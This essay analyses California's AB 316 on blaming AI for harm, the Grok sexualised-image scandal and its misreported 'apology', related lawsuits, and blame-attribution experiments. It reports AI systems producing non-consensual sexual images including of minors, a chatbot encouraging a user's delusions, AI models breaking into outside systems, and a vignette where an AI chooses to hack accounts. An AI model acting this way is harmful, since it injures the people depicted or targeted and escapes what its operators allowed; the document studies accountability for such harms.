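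The bill's opponents were mainly business groups. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that the bill put "the cart before the horse" by deciding what defendants could not argue before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue. It also warned that uncertainty would discourage investment. The Assembly committee answered that opponents had not explained what was good about letting a defendant blame its tool. TechNet, which represents technology executives, feared that the bill would create strict liability, because without the defence a company might be unable to raise foreseeability, careful design or user error.

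TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce put a narrower version of this objection to the Senate committee. They understood why legislators wanted to stop companies blaming AI, but they worried that a court might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even when it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case and defendants could still rebut it. That was a reasonable reading of the bill, which did not contain those assurances at the time.

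The amendment of 2 September 2025 added subdivision (c), which names all three subjects from the business groups' objection. A week later, the Children's Advocacy Institute told the governor that the changes had "removed opposition". LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records the final votes as 38–0 in the Senate and 78–0 in the Assembly. Assemblymember Maggy Krell called the law a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's statement, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

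Despite the amendment, the Assembly's September analysis still includes the statement that defendants might argue that an AI "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". A plaintiff could quote this as evidence that legislators meant to exclude arguments about foreseeability. But staff wrote it at least four months before subdivision (c) existed, since the Assembly privacy committee quoted it in May from an earlier analysis. The statute now explicitly protects evidence about foreseeability, and a court should follow its text.

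### What a deployer can still argue

The Assembly's staff illustrated the bill with an invented company, XYZ Corp., which makes navigation software for autonomous vehicles. To save money, the company skips recommended safety steps and does not properly test how the software responds to construction zones. A vehicle running the software comes to an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping, and severely injures a pedestrian. The example has no separate deployer, so suppose the vehicle belongs to a delivery company that bought its fleet from a manufacturer that had installed XYZ's software. The pedestrian sues all three companies for negligence, and the jury puts the damages at US$1 million.

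The delivery company may not argue that it isn't responsible because the software decided to accelerate, but it may argue that a careful delivery company could not have foreseen the accident. It could show that XYZ had advertised extensive testing and concealed the steps it had skipped, and that the delivery company's vans had driven through roadworks for six months without trouble. If the jury agrees, the company was not negligent and owes nothing on this claim.

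Suppose instead that the jury thinks the delivery company should have asked XYZ for its test results. The company can still argue that others were more at fault, because XYZ skipped the tests and, in the Assembly staff's version, the manufacturer failed to include a manual override. If the jury assigns 20 per cent of the fault to the delivery company, 65 per cent to XYZ and 15 per cent to the manufacturer, their shares are US$200,000, US$650,000 and US$150,000. Where joint and several liability applies, the pedestrian can recover the full US$1 million from any one of them, and that company must then pursue the others for their shares.

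The delivery company could lose its case if two employees had reported vans speeding up near traffic cones and nobody had investigated, because the accident would then have been foreseeable to the company whatever XYZ had hidden. The argument that the law permits therefore depends on what the company knew and did, which is what a court ought to examine. The barred argument would have drawn attention to how the software works instead.

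In practice, arguing that the harm was unforeseeable may sound like arguing that the AI acted on its own. A lawyer who tells the jury that "nobody had ever seen the software do this" is talking about foreseeability, but some jurors will hear that the software is to blame. Whether the harm counts as foreseeable will depend largely on how precisely the court describes it. Hardly anyone could predict that a particular van would accelerate at a particular road closure, but it is much easier to predict that driving software will sometimes misread roadworks. A deployer that could foresee that kind of accident should not escape liability just because the details were new.

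The argument that an AI's conduct came as a surprise may also become less persuasive over time. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns companies that after the 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems, jurors may treat an AI's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

The law helps the pedestrian less if everyone was careful. Suppose XYZ had tested the software thoroughly, the manufacturer had fitted an override, the delivery company had checked everything it reasonably could, and the van had accelerated anyway. The pedestrian's negligence claim would fail because nobody was negligent, and AB 316 does not change this. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the Senate committee that it "does not in any way limit the plaintiff's burden of proof". The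 pedestrian might still succeed against XYZ under product liability, which does not always require proof of carelessness, but that depends on older law and on whether the court treats the software as a defective product.

### How much blame-shifting survives

AB 316 removes an excuse that had never worked. The law is still useful because it spares plaintiffs the expense of defeating the excuse and prevents courts from accepting it later, when AI systems act more independently. The Assembly committee expected the law to matter most when an AI does something that nobody wanted and that can't be traced to a human design choice.

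Defendants can still shift blame in most other ways, and some of these should be allowed. If XYZ concealed a dangerous fault, it is fair to move most of the bill from the delivery company to XYZ, and the pedestrian can still collect. Victims are worse off when the blame moves to them, as Air Canada attempted with the unopened link. A defendant in California may likewise argue that a user ignored a warning or misused a product. If the jury agrees, the user's compensation shrinks, and nobody else makes up the difference.

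A company can also still blame the operator. Blaming an employee usually won't help it in court, because the company is vicariously liable for the employee's negligence. But it may help if the operator is an outside contractor, or if the company mainly wants to protect its reputation. The law doesn't require courts to consider whether the operator had any real control over the system, so it does nothing specific to prevent a moral crumple zone.

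California's ban also doesn't affect the defences that AI companies have actually used. According to the National Law Review, Character.AI, which lets users talk to artificial characters, argued in a lawsuit that the First Amendment gave users a right to receive its chatbot's speech. The court let the company raise its users' rights, but was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech. Companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal statute that shields online services from claims over content that other people provide. California cannot abolish either defence, because the US Constitution and federal statutes override state law.

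Causation is likely to be the main dispute in many cases. In April 2026 an anonymous plaintiff sued OpenAI, alleging that its model had fuelled a man's violent breakdown. Robert Tauler, a lawyer not involved in the case, called the causation "very attenuated" in the Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026). Subdivision (c) allows OpenAI to make the same argument.

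### The section's first appearance in a lawsuit

No court appears to have ruled on section 1714.46 yet, but at least one plaintiff has invoked it. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a man with bipolar disorder who used GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Lines alleges that from March 2025 the model encouraged his religious delusions, including a belief that he was the "son of man", and that this led to a suicide attempt. His lawyers cite the section pre-emptively, arguing that OpenAI may not defend itself by claiming that GPT-4o "autonomously caused" his injuries.

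The complaint overstates the law slightly when it says California recognises that the party that developed, modified or operated an AI "bears responsibility for the resulting harm". The section only removes a defence, and Lines must still prove that OpenAI is liable. The parties may also dispute whether the section applies, since Lines was hurt in 2025 and it took effect in 2026. OpenAI could argue that it does not apply to earlier events. Lines could answer that it governs what a defendant may assert in a lawsuit, and that his lawsuit began after it took effect.

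The complaint uses AI framing throughout. According to it, GPT-4o "affirmed" Lines's feelings, "insisted" that people were reacting to something divine in him, and "encouraged" his delusions. This framing doesn't excuse OpenAI, because the lawyers connect the model's behaviour to decisions by people. They allege that chief executive Sam Altman cut safety testing to a week in order to launch before Google, and that OpenAI could automatically end harmful conversations but used this ability only for copyright requests. A court has yet to test these allegations.

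OpenAI would gain little from claiming that GPT-4o acted alone, because it has better arguments. The complaint tries to show that the company knew the risk partly by citing OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But OpenAI published that figure in October 2025, months after the suicide attempt, and can argue that it does not show what the company could have foreseen in the spring. Lines's lawyers also cite OpenAI's March 2025 research linking emotional use of ChatGPT with loneliness. Section 1714.46 leaves the court to decide whether that research made a risk to people with bipolar disorder foreseeable.

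## Grok's "apology" for sexualised images

Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's wrong answer. In January 2026, several news outlets went further and treated the words of a chatbot, Grok, as a statement by the company that made it. Elon Musk's company xAI developed Grok, and X, the social network Musk also controls, offered it to users. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that xAI has since become a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceX Super Intelligence.

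### What users asked for

xAI promoted Grok as less restricted than its rivals. In the summer of 2025 it added a "Spicy Mode" that allowed sexually suggestive content. That August a reporter at The Verge found that the mode produced topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift without any request for nudity, as Molloy (2026) recalls in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, an article in the newsletter The Present Age.

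In December, X gave all its users tools for generating and editing images. Strangers began replying to women's photos with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the altered pictures in the same public threads. Some of the pictures showed children. A survivor of childhood sexual abuse made a similar request with a photo from her own First Holy Communion, and Grok altered it.

According to Computer Weekly, the group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Just over half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break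 Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

### The note and its opposite

Around the turn of the year, a user told Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". The note, signed "Grok", expressed deep regret for an image dated 28 December of two girls, aged perhaps 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing. It attributed the image to "a failure in safeguards" and stated that xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues".

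Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* reports that someone asked Grok for "a defiant non-apology" instead and got one in the same format. The non-apology described the image as "just pixels" and said people who couldn't handle innovation should "maybe log off". Other users had Grok rewrite the apology in the voice of the Star Wars character Jar Jar Binks.

People learn something from an apology because the person making it could have refused. Grok wrote a statement of regret or defiance depending on which the user asked for, so neither text was evidence of what anyone at xAI thought or planned to do.

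A company apologises through someone with the authority to speak for it and to promise changes, and xAI had given Grok no such role. Molloy says Grok cannot apologise because it isn't sentient, but Grok's apology would not be the company's even if Grok were sentient. If a cleaner at X's offices said sorry for the images, nobody would report that X had apologised, even though the cleaner is sentient.

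In the Air Canada case, the tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's answer without treating that answer as evidence of what the airline's managers believed. Similarly, xAI can be responsible for publishing a misleading note without the note being an admission by xAI.

The note's account of events is also doubtful. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) dates the launch of the editing feature to 29 December, one day after the date the note gives for the image. Some users may have had the feature early, or one of the dates may be wrong. An xAI employee could have explained the discrepancy.

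### What the headlines left out

Journalists who wrote to xAI got the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies." Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026), published on 2 January, found no official acknowledgement in the feeds of xAI, Musk or X's safety team. Yet Reuters ran the headline "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in ...", and Newsweek ran "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls". CNBC reported that Grok had said it was "urgently fixing" the issue.

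With the company as its subject, the Reuters headline might have read, "xAI offers no explanation after its chatbot posts sexualised images of minors". This adds which company made the chatbot and that the company had not explained itself. It also drops the unsupported claim about "safeguard lapses", for which the outlets' source in January was text that Grok had generated on request. A lapse suggests that adequate safeguards existed and briefly failed, but Virginia's attorney general later alleged that the company had deliberately removed standard safeguards.

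The phrase "urgently fixing" was probably the most harmful part of the coverage, because a woman whose photos were on X could have thought the danger was nearly over. Days later, Grok published at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in less than five minutes, according to a Wired review that Techdirt quotes.

*Is anyone going to take accountability for this?* (Lorenz, 2026), an issue of the newsletter User Mag, compares the coverage to quoting Google's search results as a corporate response from Google. Lorenz also quotes the technology journalist Casey Newton, who had some sympathy for reporters who asked the company for comment, got an insult, and used the only other reply they had. That explains the mistake, but the insult was the company's response, and Molloy thinks it should have been the headline.

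Even people who see the problem find the habit hard to avoid. Ars Technica put "apology" in quotation marks and explained that a user had requested it, but its first sentence still said Grok had "admitted" to generating the images. Reuters later changed its headline and added reporting.

Reporters were right to name Grok but wrong to make it the spokesperson for xAI. Molloy's own account of the image of the two girls includes the words "Grok complied", which is accurate because the program did produce the image. Naming Grok also told readers which tool was involved and where people were using it.

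### Did the wording delay anything?

Lorenz fairly describes the headlines as making it look as if somebody had taken responsibility when nobody had. Molloy goes further, arguing that such headlines shift the blame onto the chatbot and leave the people who run xAI facing "no scrutiny whatsoever". Events over the next few weeks contradict this claim about the headlines' effects.

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. X first limited image generation to paying users, which Virginia argued in its lawsuit "simply made that generation profitable". In mid-January it announced measures to stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing. Crowell's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* notes that these applied only "in those jurisdictions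 where it's illegal". Ofcom welcomed the change but continued its investigation, so an apology generated by Grok was unlikely to satisfy it.

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's functions on its network (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

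The authorities also named specific companies and people. Ofcom's case is against X Internet Unlimited Company, which provides X. In March a court in Amsterdam ordered that company, X Corp and X.AI to stop generating and distributing non-consensual nude images and child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* presented the defence as what "Grok and X said", but the fines applied to the three companies. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported that in May the prosecutor asked judges to place Musk and X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino under formal investigation along with the companies.

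Authorities were sometimes slow or powerless for other reasons. Ofcom explained in February that the Online Safety Act generally doesn't cover an image that a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless the image is pornographic or users can share it with other users through the service. It could therefore investigate X, where the images spread, but not the creation of illegal images by xAI's separate Grok service. In the Netherlands, the campaign group Offlimits went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026). X also made oversight harder. EU law requires it to report on the risks its service creates, but Vergnolle found that none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok. One report classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

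The wording may still have had an effect. Users or advertisers might have put more pressure on X in January if the headlines had made clear that it was refusing to comment. Researchers have run experiments on whether such wording changes how readers assign blame. But there is no sign that it changed how regulators, prosecutors or courts assigned blame in this case.

### Where the cases stand

The authorities opened investigations quickly, but most have been slow to finish them. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) had reached no provisional finding when it was last updated in October. Ofcom had found that some unverified accounts could see pornography on X, a fault not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed it, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom can fine X £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Vergnolle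 wrote on 3 December that the European Commission's investigation was still undecided.

The Dutch order took legal effect immediately, and each company faces a fine of €100,000 for every day it fails to comply, up to €10 million. The companies had told the court that they prohibited such images and had taken steps to block them, but Offlimits had used Grok to make a video of an undressed person shortly before the hearing.

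Women in the United States brought a proposed class action against xAI after Grok's users depicted them in sexual situations. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California refused to pause the case or move it to Texas. Minnesota banned services that let people generate such images, with fines of $500,000 for the companies behind them, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) reports that a judge declined to block that law on 4 September, even though the US Justice Department had taken Musk's side.

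Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X Corp and two companies that formerly used the xAI name on 23 November. Both states argue that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Oregon also objects to the companies offering the tool at all without adequate safeguards. That claim matters more for deployers, because a company could not defeat it simply by showing that it had made no false promises. Virginia wants up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, and Oregon's law allows up to $25,000, so the total will depend heavily on what the courts count as one violation.

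Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock-market filing. In the same week in June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website.

### Blaming the users

In its public statements about these lawsuits, the company blamed the people who used Grok, never Grok itself. In November it said that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the image tool, that it had promptly tightened its protections, and that anyone attempting to create such material should be prosecuted. It had already sued a South Carolina man in July, accusing him of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that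 this is thought to be the first time an AI company has sued a user over its system's output.

This is a much better argument than blaming the chatbot. Users chose the victims and typed the requests, and a man who asks for a picture of a colleague in her underwear knows what he is doing. Since 6 February it has been illegal in Britain to create or request such an intimate image without consent. Techdirt warned in January that users were publicly asking for possibly criminal images and might be arrested for it.

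But the users' guilt does not reduce the company's. A court may have to divide compensation into shares that add up to 100 per cent, but two people can each bear full moral blame for something they did together.

The company also controlled most of what made the abuse easy. Virginia alleges that Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. The state argues that most major developers had designed their products to refuse sexualised images. Vergnolle cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The Verge's test had given the company a public warning four months before the images flooded X.

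X then published the results. A single request both created the picture and posted it from Grok's account, beneath the photo of the woman it showed, whereas someone who makes a fake nude with an ordinary image program has to decide separately whether to post it. Much of the humiliation came from this publicity, which X had designed into the feature.

The phrase "bad actors" fits some users better than others. xAI accuses the South Carolina man of engineering his prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards. If that is true, he bears most of the blame for those images, though Virginia also alleges that the companies were slow to stop such tricks after users began trading them openly. But "Put her in a bikini" is a plain request, and when a tool fulfils requests like that about 200,000 times a day, the company that runs it is at least as much to blame as the people typing them, because it could have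 stopped all the images and each user could have stopped only their own. A claim against xAI in London's High Court is now testing whether a developer is responsible for what its users make.

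## Experiments on who gets blamed

The headlines about Grok's "apology" did not visibly slow down regulators or courts, but ordinary readers may be easier to mislead. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have run experiments to test this. In most of them, participants read a vignette, a short invented story in which an AI system does harm, and judge how much blame each party deserves. Some experiments vary how the story describes the AI. Others test whether people blame someone less for handing a task to a machine, and whether people behave worse when they delegate to a machine themselves.

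### Describing the AI as a person

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by a machine learning algorithm, for $432,500. Christie's publicity said that "an artificial intelligence" had created it. The money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that had selected and printed the image, and none went to Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist whose code Obvious had apparently reused.

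Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, based an experiment with about 320 people on the case. Their story described the AI either as a tool that a human artist used or as an artist in its own right. In some versions the work sold at a prestigious auction, and in others it broke copyright law and drew a fine.

People who read about an AI artist held the human artist less responsible, and held the AI and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible. When they divided $400,000 in prize money or fines among the people involved, the human artist's share fell and the technologist's rose. The pattern was the same for good and bad outcomes. The human artist is the closest thing in this story to a deployer, so with this wording, people assigned less responsibility to the person who chose to use the system, but more to the person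 in the developer's position.

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, examined how much people blame companies when their AI does something wrong. In one experiment, 163 people read about an AI that did something wrong, such as putting high-status staff first in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines. Some read that the AI was called Tay, and was a tall man of 30 who had a dog and enjoyed hiking. The others read only about "an artificial intelligence". Participants rated each party's fault on a separate scale from 1 to 7. Tay got more blame than the nameless AI (3.03 against 2.36), but the company did not get less. Its average rating was 6.04 when the AI was Tay and 5.63 when it was nameless, a difference that could be due to chance.

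In another of Joo's experiments, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old, then divided the responsibility among five parties. Giving the AI a name and a love of the guitar raised its share from 5.8 to 10.2 per cent and lowered the company's from 29.5 to 23.2 per cent. Joo sees this as an early sign that companies could use AI as a scapegoat.

I think this evidence is weak. The fall in the company's share was barely significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.045), which looks for a change in one direction, and would not have been significant in the more usual two-tailed test. The answer format also causes some of the shift. Because shares must add up to 100, every point given to the AI is taken from someone else, even if the participant thinks no better of the company.

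In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous health advice put several people in hospital and killed one. The two versions of the story differed in little more than grammar. In one, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure, and in the other the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." On a scale up to 100, the company's average responsibility was 72.1 in the first version and 69.3 in the second, while the AI's was 49.9 in the first and 49.1 in the second.

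Petersen and Almor did find effects once they included the students' experience with AI in their statistical model. Students with little experience blamed the AI more when it was the subject of the sentence. It was mainly students with more experience who blamed the company less in that version, and they did not blame the AI more. If the wording had moved blame from the company to the AI, both changes should have appeared in the same students.

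The largest test of wording found almost no effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 people in the United States seven or eight pages of articles explaining either language models or recommendation systems. Half the articles used anthropomorphic language, which attributes human characteristics to something that isn't human. For example, they said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the matching version said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

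Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the "developer or deployer", and the AI itself by their responsibility for various harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. Hou and colleagues used a statistical method that can provide evidence that an effect is absent, which is stronger than simply not finding one. When they combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured wording having no effect on the ranking of any of the three parties.

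This is good evidence against the idea that reading about AI in human terms quickly teaches people to excuse companies. It is weaker evidence about headlines, because the articles explained how a technology works, whereas a headline describes a particular harm. Hou and colleagues also had 97 other people read warnings about catastrophic risks from AI, to check that a single session could change anyone's mind. These readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society, but the evidence again favoured no change in how they ranked users and developers or deployers. Perhaps few general articles about AI would change those rankings.

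These results are also hard to apply to the news, because the questionnaires list the company, or someone in its place, as a candidate for blame, and headlines often don't. *The Double Standard of Ownership* describes experiments in which participants never blamed property that can act for itself more than they blamed its owner. But the researchers always asked about both, and they warn that people who are offered only one target might "seize the opportunity" to blame it. Someone who read that Grok had apologised was not then asked about xAI. If AI framing works mainly by leaving the company out, most of these experiments undo its effect by mentioning the company before they measure blame.

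### How much the machine decided

People also respond to what an AI does in a story, whatever words describe it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told about 160 people in Britain and the United States about an AI that hacked bank accounts. The versions differed in how much the AI's user had specified. Participants rated the user's and the AI's blame separately, from 0 to 100:

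| What happened in the story | User's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants blamed the user over 40 per cent less when the instruction left out the method, and blame fell no further when the AI also chose the goal. It's reasonable to blame someone more for requesting a crime than for requesting money, but participants blamed a user who had told the AI to make money about as much as one who had not asked for money at all. A deployer could take advantage of this by giving its system a target and not asking how the system meets it.

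In another version, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story. Participants judged the developer an important cause of the harm, and this lowered their rating of the user as a cause but not their rating of the AI. A deployer may therefore look less responsible if it points to the company that built its system, even if people still blame the AI just as much.

### Blame for the organisation

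The user in Carro and Lagnado's story was an individual. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) made the user an organisation, in three experiments with a total of 1,153 people. Two of the experiments used a story close to the invented triage case. In one version, a woman called Taylor goes to an emergency room with nausea and discomfort in her left arm, and the hospital's AI classifies her as non-critical. After eight hours, she either sees a doctor and gets medication, or has a heart attack and dies.

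Participants blamed both the hospital and the developer heavily. Taylor's death raised blame for all three parties, but most for the hospital. Participants also thought the hospital had the strongest duty to make sure the decision was right. In the largest experiment, they rated that duty at 4.93 out of 6 for the hospital, 4.33 for the developer and 3.27 for the AI.

In some versions the AI explained its decision. An ordinary explanation, such as that Taylor had no pre-existing conditions, made little difference to how much participants blamed anyone. This offers little support for the hope that explainable AI will make it easier to hold humans responsible. When the AI said it had ranked Taylor lower because she was a woman, participants blamed the developer more and, to a lesser extent, the hospital. Across the three experiments, the discriminatory explanation had almost no effect on blame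 for the AI.

Lima and colleagues also asked participants to explain their ratings. Those who wrote that the machine itself was to blame rated it about as blameworthy as the humans. Yet they blamed the organisation using it no less than other participants did, and blamed the developer slightly more. In the hospital experiments, people who didn't mention the developer or the hospital when explaining their view of the AI blamed the hospital a little less, which is weak evidence in the other direction. Both findings are correlations between opinions that people already held, so they can't show what would happen if a newspaper persuaded someone to blame the machine.

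### Money instead of opinions

Survey respondents lose nothing by blaming a hospital, so Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, used money in a laboratory experiment with 149 people at a German university. Each participant solved ten visual logic puzzles and then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was another person for some participants and, for the rest, an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participant whose pay was at stake could add up to €4 to the decision-maker's earnings or take up to €4 away, and stated in advance what they would do after a success and after a failure.

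After a failure, people who had relied on their own answers received an average bonus of €0.85, while those who had delegated to the machine received €1.30. When the delegate was human, the corresponding bonuses were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to a machine may help people avoid punishment in a way that delegating to a human does not.

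On average, though, every group in this experiment received a bonus rather than a punishment. The leniency amounted to about 44 cents, and it was the only statistically significant result among four comparisons (p = 0.041). Feier and colleagues also did not report testing whether the 44 cents for a machine was significantly more than the 10 cents for a human delegate, as their conclusion requires. The experiment is a reason to look for the effect elsewhere, and they say that others need to replicate it.

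Participants did not seem to expect leniency. They delegated to the machine 56 per cent of the time and to the human 46 per cent, which is not a significant difference. Those who thought they had done badly on the puzzles were the most likely to delegate, and for them delegating was the considerate choice.

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) also gives little sign that people delegate to shift blame. Participants in economic games could let an AI decide for them, either openly or without the other player being told. In a game about trust, they delegated 51 per cent of the time when delegation was open and 55 per cent when it was hidden. In a game about cooperation, they did so 24 and 28 per cent of the time. Someone who plans to blame the AI needs other people to know that it decided, so hiding the delegation should have made it less attractive.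 Delegating also spared participants from writing a justification, which may have been enough reason to do it.

*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. British participants blamed a person more for harmful content made with a language model than for harmful content made without AI.

### When a person and a machine both make a mistake

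In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad and colleagues report results that are harder to fit with the idea of the machine as scapegoat. They asked people about crashes involving cars with two drivers, one in charge and one able to intervene, either of which could be a human or a machine. In some stories both drivers made an error, the main driver by heading for a pedestrian and the other by failing to step in. When one driver was human and the other was a machine, participants consistently blamed the machine less. When both were human, or both were machines, they blamed the two about equally.

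The human drivers here resemble operators in a moral crumple zone, although these drivers had made real mistakes. When there was a person in the car, participants' first instinct was to blame that person rather than the AI.

*The Double Standard of Ownership* points out that other experiments have found that people blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. This may be compatible with the result from Awad and colleagues. Comparing a machine that crashes alone with a person who crashes alone shows which one people judge more harshly, while Awad and colleagues asked how people divide blame when a person and a machine fail together. A company whose system has a human supervisor is in the second situation, and it may find it easiest to shift blame to the supervisor.

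### Mock jurors who may not blame the AI

California's AB 316 limits what defendants may argue, but a juror can still privately blame the AI and may then have to assign that blame to a person or company on the verdict form.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how people reassign an AI's share of the blame. They gave 199 Americans two stories each from a set of four, including a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. The mock jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

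Most of the mock jurors never blamed the AI. In the main analysis, 69 of 190 (36 per cent) assigned it some fault in at least one story. Jurors did so more often when the deployer had contributed to the harm. How much fault they assigned was at most weakly related to how human-like they considered the AI systems in their own lives, which is another reason to doubt that human-like descriptions matter much.

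Three jurors who read about the leaked manuscript began with identical answers and then went different ways when they could no longer blame the AI:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror, second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another juror, second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The remaining juror, second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

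The juror who chose 55 per cent gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. The one who chose 47 per cent raised everyone's share in proportion. The juror who chose 30 per cent lowered the deployer's share and multiplied the victim's by two and a half. If the injury were worth $100,000 and the law reduced compensation by the victim's share of the fault, that juror's second answer would cut the victim's award from $90,000 to $75,000.

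How common such shifts are depends on the standard. If the deployer should absorb the AI's entire share, as an employer does with an employee's, some of that share went to the wrong party in 71 of 97 answers (73 per cent). If everyone's share should rise in proportion, as often happens in American law when a defendant can't pay, the figure is 26 of 95 (27 per cent). By this second standard, the victim took on extra blame in only 13 answers.

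Some of these shifts may be noise, because people who answer the same question twice rarely give exactly the same numbers. Where a juror had given the AI 15 per cent, Nguyen and colleagues counted any excess above 1.5 percentage points as a shift. A juror might also have had good reason to move the AI's share to the user in stories where the deployer had done nothing to cause the harm.

Even so, this is the most direct evidence that blaming an AI can help the company that deployed it. The researchers told jurors that the AI could not be at fault, but not who answers for it. One possible remedy is for a judge to instruct the jury to treat the AI's conduct as the deployer's, if the law allowed it, but AB 316 does not go that far. Real jurors would also hear from lawyers and argue with one another before reaching a verdict. Deliberation might correct a juror who had moved the AI's share of the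 blame to the victim, or might persuade the others to do the same.

### Whether delegation makes people less honest

So far the experiments have concerned people who judge a deployer. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people in the deployer's position. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to one of four ways of reporting:

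- They reported the rolls themselves. About 95 per cent were completely honest.
- They wrote rules for a machine, specifying which number it should report for each possible roll. About 75 per cent asked for honest reports.
- They trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of examples, in which the reports were accurate, sometimes inflated, or always six. About 50 per cent chose the accurate set.
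- They gave the machine a goal by setting a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". About 15 per cent chose "maximize accuracy".

In a second experiment with 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same.

Köbis and colleagues think this happens because people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes a rule has to specify that a 1 should be reported as a 6, while someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to state the lie. This fits the order of the results but doesn't fully explain why people who wrote rules were less honest than people who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected. Handing over the task seems to make some difference even when the instructions are explicit.

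The 15 per cent figure exaggerates how many people wanted to cheat outright, because all six other dial positions counted as at least partial cheating. Some people may have wanted only a small advantage, or may avoid the ends of scales. But the main findings also held when the researchers measured how much the reported rolls were inflated.

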